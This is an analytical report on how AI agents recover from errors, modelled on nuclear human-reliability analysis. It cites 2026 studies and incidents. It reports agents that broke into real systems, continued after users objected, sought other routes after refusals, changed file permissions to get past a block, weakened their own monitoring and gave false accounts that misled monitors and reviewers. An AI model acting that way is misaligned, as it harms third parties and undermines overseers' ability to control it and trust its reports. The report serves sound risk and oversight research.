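The time available to prevent harm is often measured in minutes or hours, which can't be calculated from the number of steps alone. One step may be a click that takes a second, and the next may be a command that runs for an hour. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs to act for them in an online survival game. Such a program can carry out many actions before the model receives another result. To compare an agent's nonrecovery curve with a deadline, an analyst would need the clock time of every step.

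A median recovery time of two steps does not help with actions that leave no time for recovery, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

The errors in ReInBench are also mistakes in carrying out a task, such as typing in the wrong field or using a wrong file path. Many of them interfere with the task, so an agent that keeps working will tend to run into them again. An agent that deletes someone else's files while finishing its own job may meet no such obstacle. Its chance of noticing and undoing the damage could be much lower than 55%, and ReInBench does not estimate that chance.

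Even for the task itself, recovery differs from success. Duan and colleagues compared completion rates for 727 traces with at least one error.

| Errors recovered in the trace | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Agents that recovered from every error finished far more tasks, but part of that difference arises because easy tasks make both recovery and completion more likely. Agents also completed a fifth of the tasks in which they recovered from no errors, so some unrecovered errors must not have prevented completion. In the top row, 40% of the traces failed even though the agents had fixed every known error, so either those agents failed for other reasons or the labelers missed some errors.

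Recovering from only some errors was no better than recovering from none. One unrecovered error can be enough to make a task fail, so an analyst estimating the probability of a bad outcome has to consider all the errors in a run together. Recoveries within a run are not independent. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Another possible reason is that some types of error are easier to fix, so an agent that has recovered from one is likely to recover from another of the same type.

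The four models in ReInBench are all older than today's strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, by about 20 percentage points, and the gap was about the same on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors. Newer models may well do better, but two models from one company are too few to extrapolate from.

### Correcting reasoning without feedback

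Evidence from a few years ago suggested that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models asked to criticize and revise their own answers without outside information often made them worse. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe that result as perhaps the most direct challenge to earlier optimism, but report a more favorable one themselves.

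Silver and colleagues let a model begin solving a math problem, had another model insert an error into the solution, and let the first model continue. On grade-school problems, the small model Command R7B solved 88% without an inserted error and 11% with one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96% to 43%. DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to reason at length, fell only from 96% to 89%. So by 2025, at least one model could usually correct an error in its own text without feedback. However, the inserted errors were fairly simple and may have been easier to spot than models' own errors.

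The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones lie deeper in the reasoning. In ReInBench, however, the newer of the two Claude models made fewer errors and recovered from more of them.

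However, ReInBench measures a different ability. Its agents saw a new screen or message after each action, so they did not have to find their errors by reasoning alone.

### Errors that produce a signal

Whether an agent recovers depends heavily on whether the new information reveals the error. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by making tools fail in 2,100 runs with four models. The agents reached the correct result in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. The table shows the average results for three of the nine faults.

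| What the tool returned | Correct result | Wrong result stated as fact | No result, or an admission of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timeout error | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| A refusal of permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Part of the data, with no error message | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

In one run, a tool returned half of a set of sales records, and the agent reported their total, $32,000, as the total for the full set. The correct total was $48,750. The fault left the tool's result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, so agents that received incomplete data probably gave wrong answers more often than the 38.3% shown in the table.

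When agents were refused permission, they produced few correct results but also few false ones, because they could tell that they had no data. For a risk analyst, an admitted failure is usually better than a false result, since someone else can then step in. A measure that counts only recoveries would not distinguish between the two.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured error detection separately from recovery in six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. Models trained to reason at length noticed errors less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. Telling two of the models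 to check every result made no clear difference.

Noticing a fault was only weakly related to recovering from it. Agents that noticed the fault reached the intended end state in 55.6% of trials, compared with 55.7% for agents that did not. This is partly because a wrong value may change what an agent tells the user without changing what it does. Among faults of the same kind, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened when Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models.

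Kraishan's study also shows why recovery rates should be compared with a baseline. Without a fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, agents reached the state of a fault-free run in 59.6% of trials. Nearly all of the remaining 40.4% is due to ordinary variation between runs rather than to timeouts.

Newer models depend on signals in a similar way. Lin and colleagues ran 14 agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for seven hours in their survival game. Every agent that ran out of food found some and ate. Every agent that had a building site rejected eventually found a valid one, though one agent received 468 rejections first. Recording only whether that agent recovered would leave out how long it took.

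The agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five of them built all 37 pieces of a shelter, and the guide explained on the same page how to add a door lock using two units of wood and one of stone. Three fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on once the counter showed 37 of 37. A single run of a game is not enough to estimate a rate, but omissions of this kind could form a never-recovered fraction that better error correction would not reduce.

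One remedy is to make silent errors visible. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that checks tool results against stated rules and, when a result breaks one, shows the agent which recovery tools it can use. This helped models from three companies, mainly where the fault would otherwise have blocked the task. The software cannot detect an error that no rule describes.

### Corrections that cause new faults

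A correction can also break something that worked. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to three rounds on 20 long programming tasks, with the test results from each round as feedback for the next. One set of tests checked the new features, and another checked that existing features still worked.

Correction helped a great deal overall. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.7% of the tasks on a single attempt and 55.0% with the extra rounds. But between the second and third rounds, the share of tasks in which all existing features still worked fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85% to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while it rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. There were only 20 tasks, so each of these changes is a single task. The results show that late corrections can break existing features, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens.

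Whether an action counts as a correction may depend on who is judging. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents could change the permissions on a file they couldn't read. This raised DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct results after a refusal from 9.7% to 81.9%. If someone had restricted the file on purpose, a security team would count changing its permissions as a new error.

The formula for a repaired generator that fails again also applies here. Suppose that 45% of errors go unrecovered and that one correction in 20 causes an equally serious fault that nobody fixes. The probability of being left with a fault is then

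0.45 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.48.

The new faults add little to the total because the plateau is already high. If a better agent left only 5% of its errors unrecovered, the new faults would nearly double the total, to about 10%.

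## People who notice and stop an AI agent

When an agent does not correct its own error, a person who notices in time may still be able to stop it. Nuclear analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate the chance of the same kind of recovery by control room operators. They work from the task and its conditions because there are usually too few records of any one action to produce a nonrecovery curve. The NRC offers its analysts two methods for this, SPAR-H and the newer IDHEAS-ECA.

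### Estimating human error from few data

SPAR-H splits a task into diagnosis (interpreting the situation and choosing what to do) and action (doing it). Each part has a standard error probability. The analyst multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, such as available time, stress, training and the quality of the procedures, and then adds the two parts together. Poor conditions can push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the method includes a correction. With a standard probability of 0.01 and factors that multiply to 200, simple multiplication gives 2, while the corrected value is

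(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × (200 − 1) + 1) = 0.67.

IDHEAS-ECA follows the task through five functions: detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. Operators can fail by getting one of these wrong, or by doing everything right but too slowly. The overall error probability is

1 − (1 − P(mistake)) × (1 − P(too late)).

Suppose operators have 60 minutes to start a backup pump by hand. On average they need 5 minutes to notice the problem, 15 to diagnose it, 5 to decide and 10 to act, or 35 minutes in total. If the total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, it exceeds 60 minutes with probability 0.019. With a 0.02 probability of a mistake, the overall error probability is 0.038.

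Suppose the alarm is broken, and operators take 25 minutes to notice the problem instead of 5. The average total time rises to 55 minutes and the overall error probability to 0.35. Even if the operators could then start the pump instantly, the probability would still be 0.12, three times the original value.

More time reduces the chance of being too late but not necessarily the chance of a mistake. The NRC recommends using an error probability of at least 1 in 100,000 for a single action, however much time is available, because operators may make a mistake that keeps them from ever taking the right action. This minimum is the never-recovered fraction for nuclear operators. Typical error probabilities after an accident begins are much higher, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000.

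The analyst also has to consider earlier errors in the same sequence. If the crew's probability of error is 0.02 and a supervisor independently misses one in ten of their mistakes, the probability of an uncaught mistake is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. But a supervisor who shares the crew's misunderstanding will probably miss more. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, adapted from an older method called THERP. At the "high" level, the supervisor's probability of error under THERP rises from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, and the combined probability becomes 0.011.

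New information, a different person or a different location can weaken the dependence. Time can also weaken it, although the NRC notes that ten minutes may have no effect while a change of shift could have a large one. Missing or misleading feedback can strengthen the dependence.

### Incidents disclosed in 2026

The same stages apply to a person who has to stop an AI agent, and several incidents in 2026 have partly documented timelines. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for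 tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its records. It had identified the three incidents by the next day. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its staff had found it while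 collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator.

| Agent and target | Start | Developer found it | What ended it | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Not disclosed | September 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, a real company with the same name as a fictional target | April or later | July 23–24 | Not disclosed | From July 27 |
| Claude Mythos 5, a malicious package on a public software registry | April or later | July 23–24 | The registry removed the package after about an hour; end of the run not disclosed | From July 27 |
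| Internal Claude model, an unrelated company | April or later | July 23–24 | The model stopped itself | From July 27 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, third parties | January | August | Not disclosed | Date not disclosed |

In the Medicare case, the agency confirmed the vulnerability 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to email the agency, which took five more to confirm it.

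Anthropic halted its tests on the same day it found the first suspicious records. But any incident from April had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, and the one from January for at least six months. Each run involved only 10 to 34 hours of active work, so these runs had ended long before anyone noticed a problem, and a faster stop command would have made no difference to them.

Some of the harm came within an hour. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 real computers before the registry's automatic security systems removed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. To prevent this, a person would have had to notice the upload, understand that it was real and take it down almost immediately. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two organizations that Anthropic had been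 able to reach by July 30 had not noticed the problem either.

These dates cannot provide a detection rate. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review that found three of the incidents within two days, so those three are closer to one observation of detection time than to three. Disclosed incidents are also a biased sample. Quick recoveries are probably missing, as they are from news reports of deleted databases, which makes the delays look too long. Incidents that nobody has found yet are also missing, which biases the delays in the other direction.

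The second bias can be large. Suppose companies find incidents at a constant rate, after 180 days on average, and an analyst collects data on incidents that began 90 days ago. Companies will have found only 39% of them, after an average of 41 days. An analyst who took 41 days as the average delay for all incidents would underestimate it by a factor of more than four.

New laws could also change which incidents become public. The Australian government plans penalties for AI companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Under such a law, companies might report incidents faster without detecting errors any faster.

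A thorough search can reduce the number of unknown incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but left out a group of records that included the January incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about incidents of the same kind, but it doesn't test whether the search would detect a different kind.

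### When a stop command does not work

A person who notices an error in time may still fail to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, attributes some of these failures to agents that finished a consequential action faster than anyone could react. With less autonomous agents, the most common problem was that the agent continued or escalated after the user objected (25 of 42 cases). The objection had reached the agent, so faster detection would not have solved this problem. Cutting off the agent's access does not depend on how the model responds to a message.

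Refusing permission may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. In Anthropic's January incident, by contrast, the model tried to abandon its task but had no way to, and then broke into outside systems. Giving it a way to end the test might have prevented the harm without human intervention.

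The internal Claude model stopped by itself once it recognized that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most cases. An analyst should therefore not treat the observed stop as typical, just as NRC analysts allow for the chance that an observed repair might have failed.

### How often reviewers catch errors

People miss many agent errors even when their only job is to check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested this with 12 employees of a large technology company, who judged whether an agent's answers to web research questions were correct. They used three different displays of the agent's work and always had access to its full record.

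| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Summary with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The accuracies on wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. The study cannot establish which display is best, because it had so few judgments and used different questions for each display. But reviewers misjudged 35% to 61% of the wrong answers, whereas NRC's typical error probability for nuclear operators is at most 10%. Operators train for specific emergencies and have alarms to prompt them, so an analyst should not use their error probabilities for people who check agents. The times are probably longer than in ordinary use, because participants were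 thinking aloud.

Noticing an error also did not guarantee a correct result. In an earlier study in the same paper, participants worked with the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

Expert reviewers may catch errors that agents overlook. In the three experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human scientist worked with a team of AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialist agents introduced. Many of the human's catches required scientific judgment or a look at the plots, while the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs. If the agents would have missed those errors, the human's contribution was larger than these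 percentages. However, the counts include only errors that someone caught, so any errors that everyone missed would lower the human's true share.

### Approval before the action

If an agent must wait for approval before acting, a slow reviewer delays its work but does not let it do harm. The main risk is that the reviewer approves a harmful action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do; some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions. Like the public reports on rollback, these reports do not show how often approval fails.

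Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. But people can answer fewer prompts by hand without supervising less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users did.

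Code review provides a longer record of how approval changes with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

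Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers were becoming less careful as their workload grew. Approval rates for code by human authors were flat or falling. The decline in comments is weaker support than it appears, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more often and have less to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that approving more would be reasonable if the agents had improved. The study shows that reviewers' behavior changed, but an analyst cannot use it to work out how many faulty submissions they let through.

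### When the error also disables the recovery

A reviewer often learns what an agent did from the agent's own account. In one task in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the agent's log listed three items in an online shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log. In the later experiment, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. NRC lists this kind of misleading feedback as a cause of dependence, so a second reviewer who reads the same log may not help much.

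Automatic monitors can have the same weakness. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have detected its three main incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack, the incident that concerned Anthropic most, because they accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that its environment was simulated. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

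An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in nine errors out of ten, a monitor fails to detect the error with probability 0.05 and a human reviewer with probability 0.2. In the tenth, the agent gives a convincing but false account, and the probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.9. The chance that both miss an error is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.081.

If the monitor and the reviewer missed errors independently, their average miss rates of 0.125 and 0.27 would give a 0.034 probability that both miss an error. Nearly 90% of the errors that both miss come from the one case in ten where the agent's account misleads them both.

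Monitoring that does not rely on the agent's account can reduce this dependence, and so can limits that the agent cannot change. Tallam (2026) proposes a system of such limits in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. In this system, an agent can never have more authority than the person or agent that delegated the task to it. An action goes ahead only if every relevant control permits it, so a control that fails blocks the action. A false belief or a convincing explanation does not expand what the agent may do. At PocketOS, a token restricted to the test environment would have prevented the agent from deleting the live database, whatever the agent believed.

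Tallam tested the core of the system, and the limits on delegated authority held in every trial. This supports the claim that the rules work as written, but Tallam has not tested the complete system on live agents. Anthropic's tests provide more direct evidence. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior in its incidents. The cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters in Claude Code's automatic approval mode would have blocked two. Anthropic's tests all used incidents it already knew about, so the protections may work less well on new ones.

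Hard limits can also fail. The Claude models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents. One outside partner had built all four tests, so the four failures were not independent. Isolation is also unavailable when a task requires the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August from its own testing. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

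The isolation failure was especially serious because Anthropic had left out its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. It considered this safe only if the tests were properly isolated. An analyst who multiplied the probability that isolation fails by the probability that the usual safeguards fail would have underestimated the risk, because those safeguards were switched off.

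## What the cases share and what evidence an AI recovery rate needs

The eight cases differ in what counts as recovery and in how its timing is measured. The table compares them and lists Kelly's 14 regional outages and the blackout calculation as separate cases.

| Case | What recovery restores | Clock | Observations | Share never recovered | Who or what notices the failure | Shared cause of failure and poor recovery |
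|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National grid curves | Grid power | Hours since the outage began | 85 outages | None in the record | Plant operators, at once | Storms damage lines and delay crews |
| Kelly's regional curves | Grid power | Hours since the outage began | 14 outages | None in the record | Plant operators, at once | Not examined |
| Station blackout | Grid power before the core is uncovered | Hours since the grid and the generators failed | None of its own | None in the curves, though dead batteries can prevent reconnection | Plant operators, at once | Storms can disable both grid and generators |
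| Generator repair | A diesel generator | Hours since the generator failed | 1,093 routine outages | None in the curve, though the crew may have to leave the job | Plant staff | One flaw can break two generators |
| Repairable fault tree | Any component | Simulated hours | None (assumed repair times) | Chosen by the modeler | Assumed, unless the model has hidden failures | Only if the modeler includes it |
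| Rollback | Files, databases or an agent's memory | Attempts in tests, hours or days in incidents | 50 restarted runs and 128 public reports | Unknown | Test software or a user | Deleting the data can delete the backup |
| Self-correction | Progress on the agent's task | Steps | 1,403 errors | At most 45% (desktop) or 67% (web) | The agent | A false belief can cause an error and hide it |
| Human intervention | Control over the agent | Minutes to months | 5 incidents and 69 judgments of wrong answers | Unknown | Reviewers, monitors or outsiders | The agent's account can mislead the reviewer |

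The record of grid outages is small, but each entry is a real loss of power, timed in the same unit as the deadline for restoring it. The dataset from Duan and colleagues has about 16 times as many entries, but they are routine task errors, timed in steps. Collecting more of them would add little, because the 54.8% recovery share for desktop tasks already has a margin of error of only about three percentage points, if the task errors are independent. That share doesn't measure how often an agent would correct an error that exposes a confidential file.

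Noticing the failure is also a much bigger part of the problem for agents. Operators know at once that a plant has lost power, but not how long restoration will take. An agent can often fix an error quickly once it recognizes it. Of the desktop errors that agents recognized and then fixed, 73.3% took no more than two further steps. But agents often ignore signs of trouble. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

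### A small model of an agent's errors

A four-state model shows how much the never-recovered fraction matters. The agent starts in the working state and moves to the error state when it makes a mistake. From there it moves either to the recovered state or to irreversible harm, which it cannot leave.

Suppose an uncorrected error causes irreversible harm at a rate of 0.02 per step, and the agent runs for 50 steps after making it. Both numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. The recovery figures come from the desktop tasks, where agents corrected 54.8% of errors, half of those within two steps. A constant recovery rate with a median of two steps is

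r = ln 2 / 2 = 0.347 per step.

With a harm rate h, the probability that harm comes before recovery is

h / (h + r) × (1 − e^(−(h + r) × 50)).

For the errors that agents correct, this is 0.02/0.367, or 0.055. For the others r is zero, and the probability is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. The probability of harm per error is therefore

0.548 × 0.055 + 0.452 × 0.632 = 0.32.

An analyst who applied the two-step rate to every error would get 0.055, nearly six times too low.

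About 90% of the 0.32 probability comes from errors that the agent never corrects, so faster correction would help very little. Making every successful correction instant would lower the probability only to 0.29. Raising the share of errors corrected from 54.8% to 80%, at the same speed, would lower it to 0.17.

The size of the mistake depends on the two assumed numbers.

| Harm rate per step | Steps after the error | Harm per error, 45.2% never recovered | Harm per error, two-step rate for all | Ratio |
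|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 50 | 0.046 | 0.0057 | 8.0 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.055 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.48 | 0.055 | 8.8 |

When harm is unlikely at any one step, the probability that an error causes harm is roughly the harm rate per step multiplied by the average number of steps the error lasts. That average is about three steps for errors that recover at the two-step rate and 50 for errors that last until the end of the run. The mistake is smaller when harm comes quickly, because then even errors the agent would have corrected often cause harm first.

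The constant recovery rate is also a simplification. The slowest desktop recovery took 78 steps, which would be practically impossible if the rate were constant and the median were two steps. But this simplification matters much less than the fraction of errors that are never recovered from. If one successful recovery in ten took 30 steps, the probability of harm per error would rise from 0.32 to about 0.34.

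### Adding rollback and human intervention

Rollback and human intervention are two more transitions from the error state to the recovered state. If each had a constant rate and worked independently of the others, the analyst could add their rates to r.

That addition fails when rollback and human intervention depend on the same detector. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of errors as soon as they occur. Rollback and human intervention each succeed at a rate of 0.1 per step for a flagged error, but neither happens for an error the monitor misses. These numbers are invented, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

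| What the model includes | Harm per error |
|---|---|
| Self-recovery only | 0.32 |
| Rollback, if the monitor flags 60% of errors | 0.19 |
| Rollback and human intervention, with the same monitor | 0.16 |
| Rollback and human intervention, with two independent monitors that each flag 60% | 0.12 |
| Rollback and human intervention at full rate for every error | 0.06 |

With a shared monitor, the correct value is 0.16, rather than the 0.06 obtained by adding the two rates. Even if rollback and human intervention both worked instantly, the probability would still be about 0.13 (0.4 × 0.32), because the monitor misses 40% of errors. A second, independent monitor would therefore help more than a faster restore.

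The result is worse if the monitor misses the same errors as the agent. If all the errors it misses are ones the agent would never have corrected, the probability of harm is 0.28, hardly better than with self-recovery alone. This could easily happen, because an error that produces no warning is hard for both to detect.

Rollback also has a never-recovered fraction. The annotating model classified only 35 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied as recoverable by restoring the agent's own state to just before the error alone. In 56, it attributed the fault to the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the fault after the restore. Nobody reran the agents to check these classifications.

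The remedies can also interfere with each other. A person who pauses an agent to investigate also stops it from correcting itself, much as a plant crew that leaves to set up portable pumps stops repairing the generator.

### When an error starts and ends

Researchers have to decide when an error starts before they can measure a recovery rate. For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the step they annotated as the origin of the failure with the step human labelers had called decisive. The two matched in 40 runs. The annotated origin was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. Three steps is more than the median recovery time on desktop tasks, so the choice of starting point could more than double a measured recovery time.

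The end of an error needs an equally careful definition. In one simulated office task, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. If it had found the repository another way, a test of task progress would have counted this as a recovery, even though the account still had the wrong name. A risk analyst would need a definition that also requires the account name to be corrected.

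A badly chosen definition can make recovery impossible to observe. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave five language models tasks that required a chain of tool calls. Each tool transformed a number using constants that the model could not see, and the test compared every call with one fixed sequence of correct values. After one wrong call, the model was working with a different number and could not find out the values in the correct sequence. In all 580 cases where another call followed a wrong one, that call was also wrong. The test would have given the same score to a model that corrected a fifth of its errors and a model that corrected none.

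Noorain and colleagues then fitted a model with recovery rates to these data anyway. One of its parameters measured how badly an error damages later calls. The scoring rule forced that parameter to be exactly 1, but the estimates were 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for another, and the fit passed the usual software checks. When they instead scored each call by whether it followed correctly from the number the language model actually had, an earlier error reduced later accuracy by about 15% and 32%. Before using a published recovery rate, an analyst should therefore check whether the test could have recorded a recovery.

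### Counting every error

A recovery rate also needs a denominator that counts every error in a complete set of runs, including successful ones. Agents responded to an error in 34 of the 95 failed runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, and no response fully removed the error. That does not mean that agents never recover, because the sample leaves out errors that they corrected on the way to a successful result.

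The analyst has to know why observation of each unrecovered error stopped. In one group of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter caused a crash in 26. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Such a run is a censored observation in an estimate of self-correction, because the agent lost its chance to continue, but the crash itself counts as a failure in an estimate of the whole system's reliability.

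Censoring could change the small model's result considerably. If the true never-recovered fraction were 30% instead of 45.2%, and the other errors recovered at the two-step rate, the probability of harm per error would fall from 0.32 to 0.23.

### Testing the recovery that would prevent the harm

The errors in the sample have to resemble those that could cause the harm. In 92 of the runs Wang and colleagues examined, the agents changed no shared or outside system, so those runs provide no evidence about reversing a payment or recovering a deleted cloud database.

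Such errors may be too rare to collect from ordinary use. If an agent makes a particular dangerous error once in 1,000 runs, researchers would need about 300,000 runs to observe 300 cases. They will usually have to plant errors in a copy of the real system instead. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, so researchers should compare the two where they have enough natural errors.

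A trial should cover the whole recovery, from the error until someone has verified the restored state. Many experiments test only part of it. For example, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) assumes a perfect detector that labels each state as harmful or safe. This is a sensible way to study how agents repair damage, but it leaves out the chance that nobody notices the harm. The trial also has to use the actual monitor and staff, and a deadline in clock time.

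The tester has to check for later work as well as the original data, since a restore can erase a colleague's changes, as it did in some of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments.

### Retesting after a change

A recovery rate is specific to a particular version of an agent. Duan and colleagues looked at shared tasks on which at least one of three models had corrected all of its errors. All three models had done so on only 7.8% of those tasks, and only one had done so on 52.9%. A new model could therefore have a higher average recovery rate and still fail to correct errors that the old one corrected.

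Changes to prompts, memory, tools or permissions can have the same effect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that developers freeze the changed version before drawing a fresh test sample. If they use the test results to adjust the agent, they need another sample. The paper also recommends comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one. If each of five updates lowered the recovery share by two percentage points, each might look acceptable compared with the version before it, even though the total loss would be ten points.

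### How many trials a rate needs

If the true nonrecovery probability is q, the chance of seeing no nonrecoveries in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Claiming with 95% confidence that q is below 1% requires 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 299 trials, all ending in recovery. If one trial ends without recovery, the same claim needs 473 trials.

| Nonrecovery probability below | Trials with no nonrecoveries | Trials with one nonrecovery |
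|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Researchers should choose the number of trials in advance. If they kept testing until the results supported the claim, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi tested file and database recovery in 16 types of scenario, with two texts for each, and ran each test twice. They count these as 16 scenario types, not 64 independent tests. Similarly, 300 trials might consist of ten runs on each of 30 tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, those trials would carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. With no nonrecoveries, they would support an upper bound of about 5% on the nonrecovery rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

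Multiplying the miss rates of two separately tested safeguards to support a very low probability assumes that they miss errors independently. For example, if a monitor and a reviewer each have no misses in 99 trials, an analyst could claim that each misses fewer than 3% of errors, and multiply the two figures to get less than 0.1%. Checking the independence assumption directly at the 0.1% level would take about 3,000 trials of both together, so separate testing doesn't avoid the need for many trials.

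None of these sample sizes would justify claiming a 1% nonrecovery probability for self-correction alone, since the desktop agents failed to correct 45% of their errors. Such a low probability is realistic only for a well-tested combination of safeguards or for a narrow kind of error, such as a wrong edit to a file with a complete version history.

### Recovery in published AI risk models

Some quantitative AI risk models have no separate term for recovery. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from AI misuse by combining the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage. The accompanying cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) use the same kinds of factors. A victim's ability to restore data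 from backups could affect an expert's estimate of the damage, but it does not appear as a separate number that anyone could check.

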